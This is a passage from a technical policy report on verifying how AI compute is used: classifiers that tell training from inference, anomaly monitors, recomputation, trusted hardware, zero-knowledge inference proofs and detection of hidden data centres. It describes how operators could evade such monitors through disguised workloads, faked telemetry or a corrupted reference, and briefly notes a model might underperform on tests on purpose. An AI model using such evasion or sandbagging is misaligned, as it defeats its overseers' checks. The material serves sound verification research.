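Inference has no such common rhythm, because customers' requests arrive and finish at different times. Over longer periods, its power draw rises and falls with customers' daily and weekly activity, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), whereas a training run can keep thousands of chips near full power for months. Inference also loads the chip differently in its two phases, since processing speed limits how fast a model reads a prompt and memory speed limits how fast it writes an answer.

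Memory use differs too. Running a model requires storing its parameters and cached intermediate results for the text so far, while training it also requires storing the optimiser's state and a gradient for each parameter, which is used to update that parameter.

No single one of these differences is enough to tell training from inference. A chip that trains on a third as much text can use the same energy as one that processes text without training on it. Rahman and Tajdari also compared how much arithmetic a chip does for each unit of data it moves from memory, and found that 101 of 286 inference set-ups fell within the range typical of training. A classifier therefore has to combine several signals and follow them over time.

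### A classifier that reads the chip's own instruments

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including utilisation, memory use, power, temperature, clock speeds and traffic to the host computer. They took each reading once a second, which does not slow the chip noticeably. They made 1,404 recordings on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200, totalling about 117 GPU-hours. Of the recordings, 867 were of training, 352 of inference, and 185 of other work such as video rendering and scientific simulation.

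The classifier was trained on 30-second windows of the recordings, each labelled with what the chip had been doing. Each window is described by 166 figures, such as average power, the change in memory use, and how regularly the signal repeated. The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree learns a series of yes-or-no questions that separates the labelled examples, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. The trees then vote on how to classify each new window.

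The version meant for practical use first classifies work as AI or non-AI, then classifies the AI work as training or not. The second step uses patterns over time and excludes absolute levels of power and memory use, which makes it less likely to treat characteristics of one chip or model as general signs of training.

The classifier classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It missed 1.1% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. Its accuracy was also above 99% on each of the GPU models tested that were missing from its training data.

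Almost half of the training recordings were of disguised workloads, in 20 families that the researchers developed over five rounds of trying to beat their own classifier. Once the classifier had learned from examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. A real inspector might meet a new one, so the researchers also left out each family in turn and tested the classifier on the family it had not seen. The average detection rate was then 92.2%. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2% for this test, apparently taking the overall accuracy for the average on unseen disguises.)

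Detection fell below 90% for five of the 20 families. It averaged 87% and 43% for the two that the researchers designed with inside knowledge of an earlier classifier, so an inspectorate would have to keep its classifier secret and expect it to leak eventually. Detection was at least 99.6% for the four families that spread training over several chips, which is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips.

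However, the recordings covered at most eight chips in one machine, all made by Nvidia. The largest model in the training recordings had 70 billion parameters. The inference recordings did not include a model serving many users at once, which is what a commercial data centre mostly does. The list of ordinary training runs includes no reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily.

The method also assumes that the readings are genuine. The operator controls the software that collects them, and so could send the verifier false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need tamper-resistant hardware to read the instruments, signed messages to the verifier, and proof that nobody had altered the monitoring software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores measurements for cases in which neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted,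 but these are better for detecting that a chip is busy than for identifying what it is running.

### Learning only what is allowed

A sensor outside the chip does not depend on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The verifier needs physical access to install the probe, and an operator may have good reason to refuse because researchers have used similar physical measurements to recover a neural network's design and even its parameters, as Gargiulo and Kulp mention.

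These classifiers learn from examples of the training they are supposed to catch. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested the opposite approach, proposed by Scher and Thiergart. The verifier records only permitted work and treats anything that looks different as suspicious, so it doesn't have to guess how a cheater might disguise training.

Kimpson also used a single H200. With an external coil, he recorded 23.4 hours of the current supplied to the chip while it was idle, running a model, training one, or doing other work. He trained the monitor on recordings of idle time and inference. It uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the recorded windows at random. Most windows resemble many others and take many splits to separate, so a window that separates after only a few is scored as unusual. He set the threshold so that 5% of the windows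 in a second set of recordings of permitted work scored above it. The monitor raised an alarm only when it had flagged three of five successive windows, so that a single unusual window would not trigger one.

The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training hidden by five kinds of disguise. Kimpson then ran it continuously on recordings from a separate day, which contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden in declared inference. The episodes lasted from about five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

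These are very good results from a small experiment. The model had 168 million parameters, and all 188 episodes used the same kind of disguise. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, although Kimpson counted these as detections only where the monitor was otherwise quiet between episodes. He didn't test the disguise that was hardest for both earlier classifiers, or an opponent who adjusted to the monitor.

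An alarm from this monitor also means less than one from a classifier, because it shows only that the chip did something its operator had not declared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also flagged a run that carried out the steps of training but discarded every update, so no model changed.

### Why a corrupted recording fails silently

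The monitor depends on good recordings of permitted work, which Kimpson calls the reference. These have to come from the operator's own chips, since the method relies on recognising them. An inspector would usually notice a mistake in the reference. When Kimpson left out all idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

An operator who secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording can corrupt the monitor without anything seeming wrong. The monitor may learn the pattern of training as another kind of permitted work. Or the training may end up in the recordings that set the threshold, where its high scores raise the threshold until most training windows pass. In both cases the monitor later misses hidden training and raises fewer false alarms, so an inspector who judged it by its false alarms would think it had improved.

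Kimpson therefore wants the verifier to witness the recording, under conditions in which the operator cannot train. Inspectors should also test the monitor regularly with work they know to be training. In one case this exposed the problem at once, because the monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training when it should have flagged all of it. In another case, the monitor flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed a hidden run that looked more like inference. The test therefore has to use training that is about as hard to detect as whatever a cheater might run.

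Kimpson compares this with checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is showing that the template came from a real warhead. A reference also goes out of date. In a rough check, a reference recorded over a few minutes on one day flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. Inspectors would have to witness several sessions for each declared workload, and do so again when the operator changed its models or software.

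### A thousand alarms an hour

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip. But if each of 10,000 GPUs in a data centre that followed the rules had the same rate, the monitors would raise about 1,100 false alarms an hour. If each alarm took an inspector ten minutes to investigate, more than 180 inspectors would have to be working at any time.

The real number could be much higher or lower. About 8.35 of the 8.8 hours were idle time, and the only alarm came during that time. The monitor ran on declared inference for 28.5 minutes and raised no alarms. If the true rate on inference were 6.3 alarms an hour, a period that short would still have no alarms about 5% of the time. At that rate, 10,000 chips running inference would produce 63,000 alarms an hour.

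The classifier based on the chip's own readings has a similar problem. With a false-alarm rate of 3.06% per 30-second window, it would flag about 306 of 10,000 chips run by honest operators in each window.

A verifier can do better by pooling evidence across chips, because a large training run affects many of them at once. In the illustration, about three of the 10,000 monitors would raise a new false alarm in any ten seconds. A hidden run on 1,000 chips would probably set off hundreds of monitors in that time, so the verifier could ignore isolated alarms and investigate clusters. This depends on false alarms being unrelated, and a software update could make every chip in the building look odd at once.

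Evidence can also build up over time. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the verifier uses one meter on a whole facility's power supply to look for the once-a-second cycle of training. For each five-minute window, the method calculates *p*, roughly the share of 5,000 windows without a large training run that show at least as strong a cycle. It converts *p* into a score of 1/(2√*p*), multiplies the scores of successive windows, and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

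An ordinary window with *p* = 0.5 scores about 0.7, which lowers the product of the scores. A window with *p* = 0.01 scores 5, and five of those in a row raise an alarm. The strongest possible windows score about 35, so two are enough. If no large run is under way, the product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair games, so the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long monitoring continues. This guarantee holds only if the false signals in different windows are independent.

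Kimpson and colleagues tested this on simulated data, and the method raised three false alarms in 2,000 days without a large hidden run. A verifier who watched 100 facilities and started afresh each day might expect about one false alarm a week, which inspectors could easily handle. The most effective disguise they tried escaped detection on 13% of simulated days, but in a small training experiment it needed 93% more compute to produce an equally good model. An operator might accept the extra compute for a secret military project but would be unlikely to for routine work.

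Nobody has yet tested the method on a real facility's power supply. The meter detects a regular cycle in power draw rather than training itself, so some kinds of bulk inference could trigger it, and permitted training certainly would. The method would suit a site where large training runs are forbidden, but would be of little use in a research cluster that trains models every day.

### The kind of operation and its purpose

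These experiments show that outsiders can learn something about what a chip is doing, but they do not refute the sceptics' premise, because safety research and capabilities research both include training and inference.

Suppose a perfect classifier showed that 5,000 of a company's 10,000 chips were running models, 4,000 were training them and 1,000 were idle. The share of compute going to safety could still be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

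Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model first produces many answers, and the developer then trains it on the ones that scored well. The first stage is inference by any physical measure. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for a 32-billion-parameter model, producing the answers took 49% of the time with ordinary answers and 58% with long ones. *SortedRL* (2026) puts this stage's share of computing resources at up to 70%. A one-day run on 1,000 chips would use 24,000 GPU-hours, and at 58%, almost 14,000 of them would look like inference. If the developer produced the answers in a separate building, meters there might detect no training.

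Some systems run training and inference on the same chip. *CTRL* (2026) describes one that trains a model and generates its practice answers side by side on every GPU because this is faster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the difference between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation.

How useful it is to tell training from inference depends on the rule being verified. Rahman and Tajdari cite a proposed international agreement that would restrict or prohibit training above certain compute thresholds but allow inference. Verifying such an agreement requires the distinction their classifier makes, but verifying most of the rules discussed so far also requires something else.

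| Rule | What the signals can contribute | What the verifier still needs |
|---|---|---|
| No training at a site declared for inference | Evidence that training is taking place | Trustworthy meters, and a way to follow up alarms |
| No training run above a set number of FLOP | Evidence that a run is taking place | The size of the run |
| Minimum share for customers | An estimate of the chip time spent on inference | Proof that the requests came from customers and that the outputs did not feed into training |
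| Only older models may assist research | Very little | The identity and age of the model |
| Cap on capabilities compute | A rough check on the company's log | The content and likely effect of each workload |
| Minimum share for safety | A rough check on the company's log | The same, and a definition of safety research |

Power draw and chip telemetry are best suited to verifying a ban on training at certain sites, but such a ban would also prohibit safety research that trains models there. A government could accept that during a short pause. Over several years, it would have to set aside other sites for safety training, and these signals could not be used to distinguish permitted from forbidden training at those sites.

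Power measurements are weak evidence that a training run stayed within a size limit. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computation a perfect power meter could fail to exclude. Their worst-case upper bound was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, and they found a case in which at least 41% could stay hidden. The energy used per operation varies too much for a meter to count operations. The upper bound fell to 5.9% if the verifier could re-run the declared work and impose the strictest conditions they considered. That might be good enough to catch a large violation, but much of the improvement comes from the re-running and the conditions rather than the meter.

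Kimpson's approach offers one indirect way to check purpose. An auditor could read a workload's code, talk to the staff, and decide that it was safety work. Inspectors could then record the workload's electrical pattern and check that the chips kept running it. This might work for misuse classifiers, which run much the same way for months, but researchers change their experiments often, and each new one would need its own witnessed recording. The pattern also wouldn't show a change in the workload's purpose. If a team kept the same script but changed the training examples, the current would probably look almost the same.

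## Proving what was run without revealing it

A verifier has to learn something about the training data to find out which examples a team used. But companies and governments most want to protect their data, code and finished models, and the sceptics assume that neither will ever grant the access a verifier needs. Cryptographers and hardware engineers are working on ways round this. Some of their methods let an operator prove a fact about a workload without showing the workload to anyone, and others keep the sensitive files in a guarded facility that releases only a conclusion.

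### Committing to a record

Most of these methods rely on a cryptographic hash, a short string (often 32 bytes) that a standard program calculates from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file changes the whole string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to the file. An operator can therefore commit to a dataset without showing it by giving the verifier its hash. If the operator later produces a different dataset, its hash will not match. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes the same step for a finished model, in which the provider publishes a hash and keeps the parameters secret.

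A hash can still reveal a file that is easy to guess. If the training data might be a public dataset, the verifier could hash every public dataset and look for a match. The operator prevents this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and reveals the number only when it has to produce the file.

An operator can also commit to many files at once using a Merkle tree. It hashes each file, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. With 1,024 files, this takes ten rounds of pairing. To show that one file belonged to the set, the operator reveals that file and ten of the intermediate hashes, and the other 1,023 files stay secret.

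Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out an early plan for using such records to verify compliance with rules on training. Chips would occasionally save snapshots of the model parameters in their memory for inspectors to retrieve later. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to show how it produced those parameters. Governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could escape inspection by collecting unregistered ones. The snapshots tie the developer's records to the hardware. Without them, a developer could commit to the records of an innocuous run carried out elsewhere.

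To see how a verifier might use commitments, suppose a safety team trains a 7-billion-parameter model to refuse requests for help with pathogens. The run takes 1,000 steps and uses eight GPUs for ten hours, or 80 GPU-hours.

1. Before the run, the operator commits to the code, the training examples and their order, the model's starting parameters, and the seed from which the software generates its random choices.
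2. Every ten steps, the operator saves the state of the training and sends the verifier a hash of it. The saved states divide the run into 100 segments.
3. After the run, the verifier picks five segments at random.
4. The operator delivers the code, the examples for those segments, and the saved states at the start and end of each one to a facility that both sides trust.
5. Computers there check the files against the hashes, re-run the segments and compare the results with the saved end states.

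Each segment took 0.8 GPU-hours, so re-running five takes 4 GPU-hours, or 5% of the original compute. Storage is a bigger burden. At about 14 bytes per parameter, which is common when developers save everything needed to resume training, each saved state takes up 98 gigabytes, and 100 of them almost 10 terabytes. The verifier has to store only a few kilobytes of hashes.

The verifier must choose the five segments after the operator has committed to every segment, because otherwise the operator could report those five honestly and invent the rest. Five draws will probably expose widespread falsification but miss an isolated case, as with the sample of project descriptions in a company audit.

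If the results match, the verifier has good evidence that the declared code and data produced the declared model. To show that the chips did nothing else that day, the verifier still has to compare the declared chip-hours with the hardware's capacity and rule out undeclared chips.

### Running a sample again

The re-running in the last step is called recomputation. It needs a cluster that neither side can secretly alter, and Baker and colleagues list building such mutually secured clusters among the tasks still to be done. The cluster can be much smaller than the ones it checks. Re-running 0.1% of the 21.6 million GPU-hours in the large training run described earlier would occupy 100 chips for nine days, if the operator could divide the run into pieces that fit on 100 chips.

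Two honest runs of the same computation may not match exactly. Some of the variation comes from deliberate random choices, which the committed seed reproduces, and the rest comes from rounding. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the computer cannot store the extra digit, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from one run to the next, so the results of two honest runs gradually diverge. The differences have less time to grow in short segments.

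A verifier can insist on software that always adds in the same order, or accept results that fall within a tolerance. Fixing the order can be slow. *FlashProve-Next*, a preprint by an independent researcher (Song, 2026), reports that the software behind one verification system slows inference on a single chip by 58% to 98% when it uses 32-bit numbers. Allowing a tolerance is faster but leaves some room for cheating. How much depends on the test, and some tests for inference are already very accurate. Song cites DiFR, a method that uses the same random seed for the original run and the check. It scored above 0.999 at telling a model apart from a cheaper version with 4-bit parameters, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

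Such methods require the checker to have the model, the full prompt and the seed. A company will not give these to the public but might allow them into a guarded facility. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes evidence that would identify each forward pass, the hardware that ran it and when it ran. It also proposes repeating the recomputation on several different trusted systems, so that a flaw or back door in one should make its results differ from the others.

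Much recent verification work deals only with inference, and Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, includes Amodo's work in this group. This work aims to show that monitored chips only run permitted models, which could support a coordinated pause on training. Lui sees some value in it but warns against relying on it alone. She writes that checking whether training obeys agreed limits is arguably harder but would allow some training to continue, which could include the safety training that an inference-only rule forbids.

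Memory wiping is one of the extra safeguards in the *System overview* design, which refers to a first test by Amodo. The general idea is to fill a machine's memory with random data, then request parts of it at short notice. Random data cannot be compressed, so a machine secretly keeping something else would not have room for all of it. A wipe could protect either side. In the trusted facility, it would assure the operator that its code and model were gone after the check. In the operator's own data centre, regular wipes would make a long secret training run harder, because the half-trained model has to be kept from one day to the next.

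A wipe has to be almost complete to be useful. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory. If the wipe missed 5% of that, the 32 gigabytes left could hold a 16-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. The verifier also has to know how much memory the machine contains, including memory outside the AI chips, and this requires a physical inspection. Amodo's test is a first step, but a treaty would need a procedure that hostile engineers had tried hard to defeat.

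### Hardware that vouches for the work

A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip, avoids the second run. It calculates a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program inspectors have approved. The method can cover training as well as inference, and it adds little overhead. Song cites measurements on an Nvidia H100 in which protection reduced inference throughput by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one. The start-up Lucid Computing is among the companies trying to build commercial checks on chips from such features.

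However, the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song lists several risks: somebody could steal the manufacturer's master keys, the chip's built-in software could have a flaw, or secrets could leak through physical signals such as timing. A regulator checking an American company might accept those risks, but a Chinese inspector would have to trust an American manufacturer, and an American inspector would be relying on a chip that had spent years in a Chinese data centre, where government engineers could work on it undisturbed. Baker and colleagues think built-in chip features could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other approach. They also warn of unsolved technical problems and "severe security challenges", and say operators may have to replace insecure chips.

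A signed hash also identifies a program without showing what the program does. What a model learns depends on the data file the training script reads, so the signature would have to cover the data too. Developers can deliberately make code hard to understand, and Baker and colleagues list verifying such code as an open research problem.

Both sides could instead add their own device to the hardware. Proposals for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or FlexHEGs, include devices that intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared workload. Chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, so the links between them are a good place to monitor it. The two sides could vet the devices together and fit some versions to existing chips, which would reduce their dependence on the chip manufacturer. The strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the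 chip. Researchers also have to work out how to show from the traffic alone that a cluster ran only the workload its operator claimed.

### Proofs that rely on mathematics

A cryptographic proof requires no trust in a chip or a facility. The operator does extra computation to produce a file that anyone can check with a short program. If the operator did not follow the claimed steps, it has a negligible chance of producing a file that passes. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the secret inputs beyond the truth of the claim.

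The largest public demonstration so far is FlashProve, which Anthropic released on 2 November 2026 with collaborators at several other institutions. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that the model produced a particular response. The announcement adds that such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

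The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that has about 400 billion parameters and uses roughly 16 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main measurements. The operator first spends about 39 minutes committing to the model, and that commitment covers some 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor with 24 threads takes about 17 seconds to check it. One H100 can produce proofs for about 110 tokens a second. At that rate, FlashProve would need about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to do so with the same model, according to figures from Anthropic's technical report in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA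 escribió* (2026).

Even so, the proofs take roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text as a prompt with the same model in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. A company could reduce this by proving only a random sample of its answers. At Anthropic's ratio, proving 1% would still add 70% to 95% to the GPU time used for processing, and proving 0.1% would add 7% to 9.5%.

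FlashProve covers inference, not training. It currently handles up to 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many real conversations contain, and only supports mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token. It hides the parameters but not the model's architecture. The software may also contain mistakes. The team used Lean, a system for checking mathematical proofs by computer, to verify the protocol's security properties, but the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system.

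A more basic difficulty is that FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while companies normally serve models that use rounded decimals. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, in a test of 192 stored replies generated with ordinary arithmetic, none matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. A company that honestly used its approved model would therefore fail an exact check unless it also served the whole-number version or the verifier accepted some deviation.

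Song tries to solve this by checking random pieces of the original computation, allowing for small rounding differences in each. In tests on five models, these tolerances rejected none of more than 1.8 million honestly computed blocks of the main calculations. With the default settings, though, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. Song chose the defaults to catch coarse substitutions, such as replacing the whole model with a cheaper one. Even for a small model, a full proof took about 100 times as long as producing the answer.

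Proving training would take much more compute in absolute terms. If the overhead were also 70 times, the 21.6 million GPU-hour run would need another 1.5 billion GPU-hours of proving, or 700,000 chips working for the same 90 days. A verifier would have to prove a sample of the steps, or wait for methods with lower overhead.

| Method | What it needs | Does it cover training? | What remains uncertain |
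|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | A facility both sides trust, and the operator's files | Yes | Whether a cheat could exploit the tolerance for rounding |
| Trusted execution environment | Chips with secure keys, and approved software | Yes | Whether the manufacturer and the chip's owner have left it intact |
| FlexHEG devices | Jointly vetted hardware on the links between chips | Yes, in principle | Whether traffic can show that nothing else ran |
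| Cryptographic proof | Much more compute | Not in FlashProve | Whether the software matches the mathematics |

Proofs of inference could still help verify some kinds of safety compute. *AViD Workshop 2026* says that proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful, partly because it would reveal tampering by company insiders. An auditor who had approved a model for monitoring AI agents could ask for proof that this model, and not a cheaper one, had read a sample of the agents' transcripts. But Song points out that such a proof shows that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, not which chip ran it. The proof therefore cannot show how a chip was used over time, and a developer could supply valid proofs from one building while training an undeclared model in another.

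### From contents to purpose

Baker and colleagues observe that much of verifying any rule consists of identifying the models, data and code so that someone can test them. The test for a safety pledge would be a classifier that applies an agreed definition of safety compute. It would run inside the trusted facility and release a verdict for each workload: safety, capabilities or uncertain.

This could distinguish the pathogen-refusal workload from the faster-software workload, which looked identical in a ledger. In the facility, the classifier would read the training examples and the scoring rule, and other software would run the before-and-after tests described earlier. The verifier would learn the verdict without seeing the examples or the model.

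Very little information would leave the building. A choice between three verdicts carries at most about 1.6 bits, so verdicts on 1,000 workloads amount to about 200 bytes. By comparison, a single saved state from the small run above takes up 98 gigabytes. This protection depends on fixing the questions beforehand. A verifier who could choose each question after seeing the previous answer would need only 20 yes-or-no questions to identify one possibility among a million.

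The verdict could be wrong if one side tampered with the classifier. To prevent this, both sides could commit to the classifier by its hash and run it on separate machines. The classifier might also make mistakes even without tampering, so the parties would have to test it beforehand on workloads that experts had already classified and publish its error rate. The test should include workloads that a skilled team had designed to mislead the classifier, because AI systems that read text can be fooled by it. Baker and colleagues list tests for deliberately misleading code and data as another open problem.

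Using several classifiers would help only if they made different mistakes. If three classifiers each missed 10% of mislabelled workloads independently, only one in a thousand would get past all three. Testing the finished model would also help, since a misleading project description cannot hide a large jump in the model's coding score, although a model might underperform on purpose. Inspectors could examine uncertain cases by hand inside the facility and report only their conclusions. Any cases that remained uncertain could count as capabilities compute, just as SALT II counted certain bombers until their owner proved they should be excluded.

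A classifier can't detect an intention that left no trace in the files, so checking a promise about the aim of research would still require interviews and project plans.

Commitments are more helpful when purpose depends on later use, as with the error-spotting model that a safety team trained in March and a product team used in September. If the company had to commit to the inputs and outputs of every workload, the March model's hash would appear among the inputs to the September run. A verifier could see the connection without seeing either model. If the product team altered the model first, its hash would change, but the company would have to declare where the altered version came from.

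### Whether more assurance exposes more secrets

In *Proving the Negative*, an article for War on the Rocks, Daley argues that even if monitors never see a model, each further piece of assurance can reveal something of strategic value, which feeds the vicious circle he fears. In the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year, each inspection would have provided some assurance but also an opportunity to spy.

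Daley draws on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one state can also expose the other's vulnerabilities. The problem is worst when permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector may learn commercial secrets by visiting it. An AI cluster may likewise serve commercial products, research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking one training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and where the bottlenecks are.

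Even if the reports contain only verdicts, their timing might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and gaps might show how reliable its chips are. A rival could combine these clues with satellite images, hiring records and published papers. It could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI, so a government has to consider what future systems might infer as well as what analysts can infer today.

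Some verification methods leak more secrets each time they are used. *Sable* (2026) describes a proof system for models whose parameters are already public. If a company used it for a secret model, about 20,000 proofs would reveal the parameters. A service that proved 1% of a million daily requests would reach that number in two days. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that commits to a record of a 7-billion-parameter model's whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zero-knowledge proof for the same model took 388 seconds. The method then reveals only a small part of that record, but each proof includes some of the model's internal values and parameters.

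Zero-knowledge proofs were designed to avoid that kind of leak, but working systems can leak information in other ways. Anthropic warns that the time FlashProve takes to produce a proof could reveal something about the parameters. Song adds that if an honest provider sometimes fails to produce a proof because of rounding, the failures reveal information about the hidden computation.

These drawbacks are real, but they don't have to grow with the amount of assurance as they did in 1963. Seven inspections instead of three would have put foreign officials on Soviet soil four more times. Recomputing seven segments instead of three inside a sealed facility tells the verifier only whether four more segments match. The facility would hold more of the operator's files, so a break-in would do more damage, but the verifier's ordinary report would be hardly more revealing.

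The parties can also reduce how much the reports reveal. A single verdict at the end of each month would hide how experiments vary from week to week, but a violation might then continue for a month before outsiders knew. If an operator had pledged to spend 25% of its compute on safety, it could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its committed safety hours were at least a quarter of its committed total, without revealing either number. The proof would be only as reliable as the evidence that the total included every chip.

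Daley proposes a design requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the fact of compliance from all other information, and the inspected party should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A sealed facility with fixed questions and verified memory wipes would partly meet this requirement. Daley regards it as conjecture whether anyone can achieve filterability against a hostile state, and no engineering test has yet settled the question.

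His main example, in which the United States and China declare training runs above a certain size, is also easier than checking purpose, because monitors would mainly need to know how large each run was. A classifier for safety research needs the code and the data, and the before-and-after tests need the model itself. Companies might agree to share these with a domestic regulator that had a secure laboratory and criminal penalties for leaks. A government would be more reluctant to send its best model to a building it shared with a rival, even if engineers vouched for the memory wipes.

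How much exposure a government should accept depends on the alternative. If the alternative is no agreement, refusing access keeps its secrets safe. David (in Somerville) instead considers a case where a treaty has already paused training and shut data centres, and verification tools would let them reopen. A government in that position would have to weigh the secrets it might reveal against what it would lose by leaving its chips switched off.

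## Hidden data centres and switched use

A verifier can use a guarded facility to confirm what a declared workload did, but not to show that a company or country has declared everything. The sceptics' last premise is that capabilities research could run on chips the verifier doesn't know about, or that a cluster doing genuine safety work during an inspection could be switched to capabilities research afterwards. The verifier therefore has to find hidden hardware and detect any switch before the new work produces important results.

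Hidden compute distorts a company's reported safety share more when it is concentrated in that company. If every company in a country hid 1.5% of its chips, one that reported a safety share of 25% would have a true share of 24.6%. If the same number of hidden chips all belonged to one company with a tenth of the country's chips, they would make up 15% of its total, and a reported share of 25% would mean a true share of about 21%.

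### Finding chips that nobody declared

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs or data centres. A state can use five of them without the suspected country's permission: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three more require the suspected country to admit inspectors to its data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The last two require chips that report their location or send an alert when used for a forbidden purpose.

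A chip registry would record each chip's maker, owner and location from the day it left the factory. Inspectors could test the entries by visiting a random sample. If 1.5% of registered chips were missing from their recorded locations, a check of 200 would find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. Sampling the registry cannot find chips that were never registered, so governments would also compare sales, customs and payment records with the declared data centres. Wasil and colleagues give the example of a region that suddenly imports far more GPUs than its declared sites could need.

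Such a gap has already appeared. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is grounds for an investigation but doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing GPUs went to China.

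Even an accurate registry records a chip's location and owner but not its user. US rules generally let Chinese customers rent chips in data centres outside China, subject to some screening. A verifier looking for a company's undeclared compute would also need cloud providers' customer records.

Large data centres are hard to conceal because they need so much cooling. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's researchers count the cooling units and fans in satellite images to estimate how much power a site consumes. Epoch AI uses the images and permits to estimate the largest sites' power, computing capacity and cost, and publishes the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of data centres in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and Memphis, Tennessee, with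 commercial announcements about them. It found inconsistencies, so satellites can also expose misleading declarations about known sites.

Smaller sites are harder to notice. If each chip, with its share of the cooling, drew 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 chips would need 140 megawatts, but 1,000 would need only 1.4 megawatts, as much as many ordinary buildings use. Wasil and colleagues think accurately measuring a facility's energy use would give a reasonable estimate of the FLOP it performed, though coarse readings may reveal only large violations.

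Inspectors can find out whether a suspicious building contains AI chips by going inside. They would probably need activity logs from the chips to learn whether a forbidden training run had taken place on them.

People can reveal what records and satellites miss. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying for verified information, as the US financial regulator does. In 2016 three whistleblowers revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in awards. A state could stop its engineers from contacting a foreign inspectorate, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews.

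Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three use equipment: security features inside chips, taps on the links between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues intend each complete layer to cover both declared and undeclared compute. But a power meter only works where someone has installed it, so the equipment has to be combined with some way of finding the chips. They treat satellite images and open sources only as less robust supplements to the six layers.

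| Method | Can it reveal hidden chips? | Can it reveal a switch at a known site? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and supply records | Yes, as a gap between chips sold and chips declared | No | Misses chips absent from the records |
| Satellites and energy data | Yes, at large sites | Rarely | Small sites look ordinary |
| Site inspections | Yes, once suspicion points to a site | Only with reliable logs | Need permission to enter |
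| Meters, taps and chip features | Only on chips that have them | Sometimes | Need tamper-resistant equipment |
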